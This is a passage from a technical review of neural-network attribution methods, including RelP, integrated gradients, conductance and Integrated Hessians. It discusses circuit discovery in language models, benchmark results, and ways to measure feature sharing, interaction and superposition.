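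When both were scored with IG on activations, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, a difference due entirely to the choice of units. This closed most, but not all, of the gap between neurons and SAE features, so Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method.

### How RelP replaces the integral

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes an output's value backwards through a network according to fixed rules. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at the same time. In practice, the computer runs the model normally but treats parts of it as constants during the backward pass:

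| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of a layer's input | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The denominator is constant |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$, with $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1 | $\sigma(x)$ is constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The attention weights $A_{qk}$ are constant |
| Product in the MLP | $g \cdot u$ | Both gradients are halved |

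This can help with the SiLU, whose slope is 0 at about $x = -1.28$, where its output is −0.28. Gradient times input is therefore 0 at that point. With $\sigma(x)$ held at 0.22, the slope becomes 0.22 and the attribution is −0.28, the whole output. IG from zero would give the same result but take several steps.

The halving prevents double counting. For the product $3 \times 2 = 6$, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, and halving gives 3 to each. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule and a zero baseline, RelP satisfies completeness without integration.

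However, completeness can fail with a contrasting prompt. The SiLU changes by exactly 1 between $x' = -1$ and $x = 1$, but RelP uses the constant from $x = 1$ and gives $2 \times 0.73 = 1.46$.

The axiom that RelP gives up altogether is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made this objection to relevance propagation in 2017. The halving rule is enough to show the problem, with the function $x_1^2 x_2$ and a zero baseline:

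| How the network computes $x_1^2 x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| RelP, $(x_1 \cdot x_1) \cdot x_2$ | ½ | ½ |
| RelP, $x_1 \cdot (x_1 \cdot x_2)$ | ¾ | ¼ |
| IG, either way | ⅔ | ⅓ |

This drawback matters less for ranking the units of one fixed model than for explaining a function. It still means the scores depend partly on rules that someone has to choose for each architecture.

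RelP takes one backward pass and is less affected by noisy gradients. Jafari and colleagues compared it with attribution patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like those about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and RelP had 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. This test didn't include IG, but they also compared RelP with IG on feature circuits in Pythia-70M. The two were about equally faithful, although IG took ten steps.

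### What each change contributed

With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and remainder scores with about 200 MLP activations, which put neurons level with SAE features. The two changes contributed separately:

| Units | Scoring method | Result on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | IG | Circuits about 100 times larger than with MLP activations |
| MLP activations | IG | Somewhat larger circuits than with SAE features |
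| MLP activations | RelP | About as small and faithful as with SAE features |

RelP also improved circuits of MLP outputs and of the residual stream. It helped SAE features only slightly on MLP outputs and not at all on the residual stream. Neurons therefore caught up with SAE features partly because the new scoring method works better for neurons.

The main pattern also held when the researchers scored units from a zero baseline instead of using contrasting prompts. In Google's Gemma 2 models, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP outputs, and close in size to those from SAE features.

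For connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and compared RelP with an IG method that moves the input. RelP did best, with a faithfulness above 0.8, but it still needed about 100,000 connections, which is far too many for anyone to read even if they are a tiny part of the model.

The researchers also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50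 similar questions. These interventions show that the selected neurons affect the answer, but the researchers chose the neurons and each group's multiplier after looking at the results.

Neurons can be harder to understand than features even when their circuits are equally sparse. In the agreement circuits, one important neuron responds negatively to plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, to certain verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

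### Where the IG variants stand in 2026

The usual standard for comparison is *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that tests circuits across tasks and models. Arora and colleagues report one of its scores, the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. These are the results for connections between attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1:

| Method | John and Mary | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
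|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method here, but the result they report, from the best of several RelP variants, only ties with a single ordinary gradient. On average, neither version of IG improves on attribution patching. RelP's clearer advantage in the agreement tests may therefore depend on working with individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs.

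The ranking of methods varies by model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites EAP-IG as the method with the best average across the benchmark, with other attribution methods competitive, and warns that attribution scores vary widely between inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable scores worked particularly well in a competition on the same benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks for each circuit because the choice of replacement activations can reverse the ranking of methods.

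EAP-IG remains in regular use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as suited to large-scale analysis because it scores all components at once. But there are now other ways to correct attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes one that accounts for second-order effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests whether the estimation errors found by measuring a few effects exactly can help correct the other estimates, after accounting for the computation those measurements require. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses no contrasting prompts and looks for patterns in the gradients across paraphrases of a task.

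Conductance is missing from the comparison on Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues consider it arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution don't use it.

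## Using attribution to study feature entanglement

A circuit lists the units behind one behaviour, but those units may also take part in other behaviours, and the effect of one may depend on the state of the rest. People call both situations "entanglement". The first is sharing, where several features or classes use the same hidden unit, and the second is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

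Either can occur without the other, as two small networks show. In both, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,1)$.

| Network | Integrated gradients | Conductance, split by input | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: $h = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, $F = h$ | ½ and ½ | $h$ gets ½ from each input | 0 |
| Product: $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$, $F = h_1h_2$ | ½ and ½ | $h_1$ gets ½ from $x_1$, $h_2$ gets ½ from $x_2$ | 1 |

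The second difference is

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0),$$

which is the part of the change that the two features produce only together.

Integrated gradients gives the average and the product the same attributions, so it reveals neither sharing nor interaction. Conductance shows that the inputs share a unit in the average and use separate units in the product, but it doesn't show that the product needs both inputs. Testing that requires running the network on mixed inputs such as $(1,0)$, or measuring how the slope for one feature changes with the other.

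### Filters that matter for several labels

Conductance has given only limited direct evidence on sharing, mostly examples in the 2018 preprint by Dhamdhere and colleagues and class averages in the ResNet-152 experiments of Lundstrom and colleagues. Neither paper checks the method on a network whose sharing was already known.

The GoogLeNet filters for glare and for red areas each had high conductance for photographs with different labels, and the preprint shows two such photographs per filter. A filter that the researchers had selected for the label "meerkat" had high conductance for a titi, a small monkey, and one selected for "cheeseburger" had high conductance for a bagel. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't count how many of the 5,484 filters matter for several labels, so the examples show only that some do.

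The glare filter also seems to detect a single thing that occurs in many kinds of picture. That makes it important for several labels without being polysemantic. Conductance averaged by class can't distinguish such a filter from one that mixes features. For example, suppose the superposed unit $h = f_1 - f_2$ from the background section gives class A the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and class B the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. A glare-like unit $g = f_3$, by comparison, feeds both scores directly. The baseline is zero, and each example contains only the feature that its class uses.

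| Unit | Conductance for A's score on an A example | Conductance for B's score on a B example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = f_1 - f_2$ | 1 | 1 | $f_1$ for A, $f_2$ for B |
| $g = f_3$ | 1 | 1 | $f_3$ for both |

They differ only in the last column. We can fill in that column with conductance here because the features are themselves the inputs. In a photograph, the inputs are pixels, so a person has to look at the highlighted patches and decide whether they have something in common.

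The superposed unit also shows how sharing a unit can make features interact. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, $h$ and A's score stay at 0, although $f_1$ alone would have raised the score to 1. The second difference is −1. The conductance of $h$ on this input is 0, which is its correct share of the change in output but does not show the interference.

### One sign per sentiment filter

Dhamdhere and colleagues ran about 4,000 sentences through the sentiment network and recorded whether the conductance of each of its 256 filters was positive, negative or within 0.01 of zero. Very few filters had positive conductance for some sentences and negative conductance for others. The researchers describe this as a division of labour between positive and negative sentiment.

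Much of this pattern probably follows from the architecture. The network takes each filter's highest activation in the sentence, passes these values through a layer of ten neurons and then computes the score. If the steps after the maximum were exactly linear, a filter's conductance would be its change in activation times a fixed weight. A ReLU filter's highest activation will usually be above its value for an all-zero baseline, so the sign of the weight would determine the sign of the conductance for nearly every sentence. The removal tests suggest that these steps are close to linear.

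A constant sign is therefore weak evidence about how many things a filter responds to. A filter that responded to "delightful" and, for unrelated reasons, to "car chase" would have a constant sign if both phrases raised the score. The finding implies that few filters push the score both up and down, but filters could still have several meanings.

It is also unclear whether the negation filters hold one feature or several. The sentences with high conductance for the "not good" filters include one with "if not memorable" and another in which diners "barely give a thought" to the cooks. "Barely" weakens a statement without negating it. The list for "not bad" includes "never boring" and "nothing to sneeze at". The answer depends on whether we count negating and weakening as the same feature.

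Negation is also an interaction, since "not" reverses the effect of "good". Conductance divides a filter's share between the two words, just as it would for a filter that added a separate contribution for each. To tell the two kinds of filter apart, one could run the filter on the sentence with both words, with each word alone and with neither, and compute the second difference.

### Class-by-class profiles

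Averaging attributions over one class at a time gives a more systematic picture than selected examples. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the units in a dense layer near the output of ResNet-152, then removed them in different orders. The order mattered for lemons when they ranked the units on lemons, but hardly mattered when they ranked them on all 1,000 labels. This suggests that different labels depend on different units.

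They took the idea from a paper about Mars rovers. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, trained AlexNet on 1,132 rover images of close-up rock, distant landscape, drill holes, rover parts and the sun. They used integrated gradients on a straight line from zero activations, not conductance. If $A_{ij}(x)$ is the attribution of class $j$'s probability to neuron $i$ for image $x$, they compute

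$$E^{k}_{ij} = \text{average of } A_{ij}(x) \text{ over the images whose true class is } k.$$

Each neuron then has a five-by-five table, with a row for each true class and a column for each class whose probability it affects. On landscape pictures, one neuron raised the probability of "distant landscape" and lowered the probabilities of the other four classes. On pictures of the sun, it wrongly raised the probability of "distant landscape" and lowered that of "sun". An average over all pictures would combine the helpful effect with the harmful one.

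The five probabilities always add up to 1, so a neuron that raises one of them must lower at least one other, and $\sum_j A_{ij}(x) = 0$ for every neuron and image. Having both positive and negative values in a neuron's profile in these tables is therefore unavoidable and isn't evidence that several classes share the neuron. Attributing the scores before the softmax would avoid this constraint.

In the Mars study, Lundstrom and colleagues also ranked the neurons separately for each class, by how much they reduced the training loss on that class's pictures. They took the top 5% of each ranking and found that most of these neurons were on only one of the five lists. They concluded that most highly effective neurons work for only one class. But five unrelated lists would overlap about as little. If each neuron had an independent 5% chance of being on each list, about 90% of the neurons on at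 least one list would be on exactly one. The small overlap is evidence against a common core of neurons that all five classes need, but it doesn't show that training separated the classes more than chance would.

The removal test is better evidence. When the researchers switched off the 400 neurons that contributed most to "drill hole", accuracy on drill holes fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes didn't change. Part of this selectivity comes from the ranking, because a neuron that strongly supports a rival class lowers the probability of "drill hole", so it ranks near the bottom and isn't switched off. The five classes are also easy to tell apart, since they are as different as the sun and a drill hole.

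Averages can hide sharing altogether. Suppose a unit contributes +2 on half of the pictures in a class and −2 on the other half. Its average is 0, the same as for a unit that does nothing. The root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value, prevents the cancellation but loses the sign:

| Contributions on two pictures | Mean | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 2 |
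| +2 and +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting both numbers distinguishes all three cases. Neither number shows what the pictures with +2 have in common.

### Overlapping lists in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied neuron sharing in language models including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They considered three ways to rank neurons for a class of texts: by average absolute activation, by the weights of a linear classifier trained on the activations, and by comparing the average activations of different classes. None of these uses integrated gradients or conductance. They mostly used average absolute activation, because switching off the neurons it ranked highest reduced performance on the intended class the most.

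They call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the top 30% for more than one class. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, about double the 30% that two random lists of this length would share. However, a neuron whose activation is always 5 would probably be near the top of both lists without distinguishing the reviews. Its conductance would be zero if its activation stayed at 5 along the whole path.

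Haider and colleagues then looked at how strongly each neuron responds. Within one class of texts, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different classes often have different centres. They therefore tried to erase a class by setting a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for that class. The table compares this with switching the same neurons off completely. It gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first for the targeted class and then for the other classes.

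| Model and texts | Whole neurons off | Only the class's range off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 and 15.5 | 84.9 and 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 and 15.4 | 78.2 and 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 and 66.0 | 93.5 and 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 and 91.2 | 98.6 and 66.3 |

In GPT-2, blocking a range erases the class almost as well and does much less damage to other classes. In Llama, the damage to other classes is smaller than before but still severe. The abstract describes the overlap between the curves as minimal, which doesn't fit the results for Llama. On texts labelled by emotion, 42% of the comparisons between classes in Llama had an overlap above 75%, and only 4% had one below 25%.

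Separate ranges don't necessarily mean separate features, either. A neuron that measured how positive a review is would have high values for good reviews and low values for bad ones. It could appear on both lists, with a different range for each class, and still represent a single feature.

The online post *do we need sparsity afterall* ranks neurons in Gemma-2-2B by attribution patching between two nearly identical prompts. According to the post, most of the model's MLP neurons are polysemantic and looking at their activations is usually uninformative, but the ranking isolates a small set of neurons. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero. The ranking therefore identifies the neurons that matter for one difference between texts, but it doesn't show what else they respond to. The post calls its results highly experimental.

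### Applying integrated gradients twice

Interaction requires a different calculation. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, illustrate the problem with exclusive or (XOR), a function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A smooth version is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the slope with respect to each input is $1 - 2\alpha$, which averages 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0 to both inputs, as it does when both are off. The totals are correct, since the output is 0 in both cases. But when both inputs are on, either one alone would have raised the output, and only their combination brings it back to 0.

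Their method, Integrated Hessians, uses the fact that an integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input. One can therefore apply integrated gradients to the attribution of feature $i$ and ask how much of it comes from feature $j$. For two different features, this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

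The second derivative measures how fast the slope for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. What remains of a feature's attribution after subtracting its interactions is its main effect:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \mathrm{IG}_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Gamma_{ij}.$$

The entries sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. For XOR with both inputs on, the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere and $\alpha\beta$ averages ¼, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are both −½. The main effects are +½ each. When both inputs are off, all four entries are 0, so the method distinguishes the two cases.

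The sizes are harder to interpret than the signs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that, under modest assumptions, a function splits in only one way into main effects and pure interactions relative to a baseline. With two features, the pure interaction is the second difference. Integrated Hessians moves half of it into the main effects:

| Function at $(1,1)$ | Account | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Together |
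|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Pure effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Integrated Hessians | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| XOR | Pure effects | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| XOR | Integrated Hessians | ½ | ½ | −1 |

Someone who read the second row literally would conclude that $x_1$ has an effect of its own, although the product is 0 whenever $x_2$ is 0.

A table of pairs also cannot separately represent interactions among three or more features. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with all inputs going from 0 to 1, Integrated Hessians gives 1/9 to each feature and 2/9 to each pair, even though the output stays at 0 unless all three inputs change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe interaction methods by how they distribute such synergies, and argue that the right distribution depends on the user's goal.

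A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero except at the bends, where they don't exist, so a direct calculation finds no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{c}\log(1 + e^{cz})$, without retraining the network. (The paper's formula has a stray minus sign in the exponent.) A larger $c$ gives a sharper bend and a closer match to the original.

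Take $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 if either input is 0. Calculating the interaction directly with ReLU gives $\Gamma_{12} = 0$. With softplus, the value approaches $\tfrac14\ln 2 \approx 0.17$ as the sharpness $c$ grows. The whole interaction lies in the bend, and smoothing widens the bend enough for sample points to fall within it. A sharper bend needs more points, and the bound on that number that Janizek and colleagues prove for a one-layer network grows with the square of $c$.

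The researchers tested Integrated Hessians on artificial data with ten features, where the label was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions. The network's predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with the label, so it had probably learned the planted interactions. The researchers removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast the error rose. According to the paper's text, Integrated Hessians beat the four other methods on all five types of interaction, but a caption makes an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. That index is far slower. The researchers estimated that it would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features.

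Integrated Hessians can also be used to examine negation. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT, a small transformer, predicted positive sentiment with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network predicted negative sentiment with 97.6% confidence. The method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT and mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as between "movie" and "bad". These interactions agree with the predictions and help explain them, but they come from only one sentence.

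In a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, the presence of Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its attribution varied widely between samples. Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to trace part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and confirmed from separate data that the two drugs interact in this way.

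### Different axes, different entanglement

Inputs such as words and drugs are given in advance, but there is more than one way to describe the activations of a hidden layer. Suppose a layer represents two features, $a$ and $b$, and the output is simply $F = a$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the units

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad F = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}.$$

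At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, with a zero baseline, $u$ and $v$ both rise to $1/\sqrt2$. The output's slope with respect to each is also $1/\sqrt2$, so each unit gets an attribution of ½. In the original axes, $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. The layer and the output are the same, but someone who looked at $u$ and $v$ would report that both contribute equally, while someone who looked at $a$ and $b$ would report that only $a$ contributes.

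Interaction depends on the axes too. The function $F = uv$ is a pure interaction between $u$ and $v$. Written in terms of $a$ and $b$, it is

$$uv = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{2},$$

a sum of two separate effects with no interaction at all. Apollo Research's argument about rotations, described earlier, doesn't remove this dependence. It requires a method to treat every set of axes by the same rule, and the attributions still change when the axes do.

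Arora and colleagues suspect that activation functions give neurons some advantage, but this doesn't guarantee that neurons match features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, 2025) found that in networks like AlexNet, principal components were significantly more interpretable than neurons and also strongly affected the network's function. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The Mars study used AlexNet, so its profiles might look different, and perhaps clearer, along these directions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with learned dictionaries and points out that superposition can undermine neuron-based explanations.

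### Choosing axes with fewer interactions

If the number of interactions depends on the axes, one can look for axes that have few. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, attempt this for whole networks. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards:

1. It finds the principal components of each layer's activations, drops directions that barely vary and rescales the rest to equal variance.
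2. For every example, it computes how each direction in the layer affects each feature in the next layer. It then rotates the axes to line up with the main patterns in these effects.
3. It drops directions that have almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the strength of their effect.
4. It measures the link between each pair of features in neighbouring layers with integrated gradients.

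The last step uses the straight-line version of integrated gradients for hidden layers, with zero activation as the baseline. It attributes a feature of the next layer instead of the network's score. For ReLU layers, Bushnaq and colleagues use the gradient at the actual activations instead of computing the integral. The result is the same because they treat the biases as an extra input that also starts at zero, which makes the gradient constant along the path. They summarise each link over the dataset by its root mean square to avoid the cancellation described above.

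These attributions measure how much one feature contributes to another, so "interaction" here means a link between layers. Such a link can be linear, with no second difference. A network with fewer links is easier to trace, but the features within a layer may still not act independently.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their axes with principal components by deleting links, weakest first, until performance dropped. Their axes helped more in some types of network than in others.

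The test on addition modulo 113 used five small transformers trained from different random starting weights. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so an ideal feature would contain only one frequency. Among the most important features, 74 came close to this ideal with the new axes and 68 with principal components, but one network accounted for the whole difference. With the new axes, the attention layer needed fewer links in all five networks, and the MLP needed fewer in three.

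The method succeeded most clearly on small image classifiers. The new axes always needed fewer links. In the network the researchers examined most closely, 25 links between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. At each layer, a single direction was almost solely responsible for separating animals from vehicles, and in the final layer it did so almost as well as the whole network. Principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the animal–vehicle direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This suggests that the network uses the direction as expected, although some rise is unsurprising because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

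In GPT-2 small, the method brought little benefit. With either set of axes, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the links before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new axes did only slightly better. The first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but so did the first principal components, and the other directions they examined were hard to interpret. One of these had its strongest activations mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that pattern didn't explain its weaker activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

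One possible reason is superposition. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that each feature can have its own axis. If a layer stores $f_1 - f_2$ in a single dimension, no rotation can separate the two features. But the failure doesn't prove that superposition is the cause, because the researchers haven't proved that their rotation always finds the axes with the fewest links.

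### Measures that don't use attribution

Elhage and colleagues measured superposition directly in their toy models. If the layer represents feature $i$ by the direction $W_i$, and $\hat W_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality, also known as its capacity, is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature whose direction is at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. The two features in $h = f_1 - f_2$ have directions 1 and −1 in a single dimension, so each has a capacity of ½. Rotation doesn't change capacity, so $a$ and $b$ above each have a capacity of 1 even though the units $u$ and $v$ both respond to both features. Unlike conductance, capacity can therefore distinguish superposition from features that are at right angles but not aligned with individual units.

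Capacity has two limitations. To compute it, one must know the feature directions, which is possible in a toy model but requires a learned dictionary in a real one. It also does not measure whether the model uses a feature. In the example with $F = a$, the feature $b$ has a full dimension to itself but no effect on the output, so its attribution is correctly 0.

Other measures start from the inputs that activate a neuron. According to Haider and colleagues, Kopf and colleagues cluster the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and have a language model summarise each cluster. Any set of texts will form some clusters, so a measure like this needs a baseline. One can cluster randomly chosen texts in the same way and count the neuron as polysemantic only if its own clusters are clearly more distinct. The overlap figures for AlexNet and GPT-2 also need to be compared with chance.

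*Linear Lens* includes a statistical test that labels a neuron monosemantic, polysemantic or dead. The test measures how much each incoming neuron influences that neuron, then uses the entropy of these influences, a measure of how evenly they are spread, to choose the label. This is still close to attribution, applied to a neuron instead of the output. An even spread doesn't necessarily show that a neuron has several meanings, because a neuron that detects faces might be influenced equally by detectors for eyes, noses and mouths.

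Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that sharing may sometimes be a by-product of interaction. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might be storing two unrelated features, or it might be computing their combination, "fashionable". To look for such combinations, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on a layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and then a second model to predict what the autoencoder had missed. The second model includes a term for every pair of features,

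$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i f_i)\odot(v_j f_j),$$

where $v_i$ is a learned list of numbers for feature $i$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A pair contributes only if both of its features are active.

The second model reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from its linear part, which contains no interactions. Claflin then changed the strength of one learned combination and measured the scores of four groups of words (formal or casual, and strongly or weakly emotional). The effect of formality depended on emotion ($p = 0.027$), and changing the linear part produced no such dependence. This tests for interaction directly, using the same four-way comparison as the second difference, but it covers only one combination selected from 7,500.
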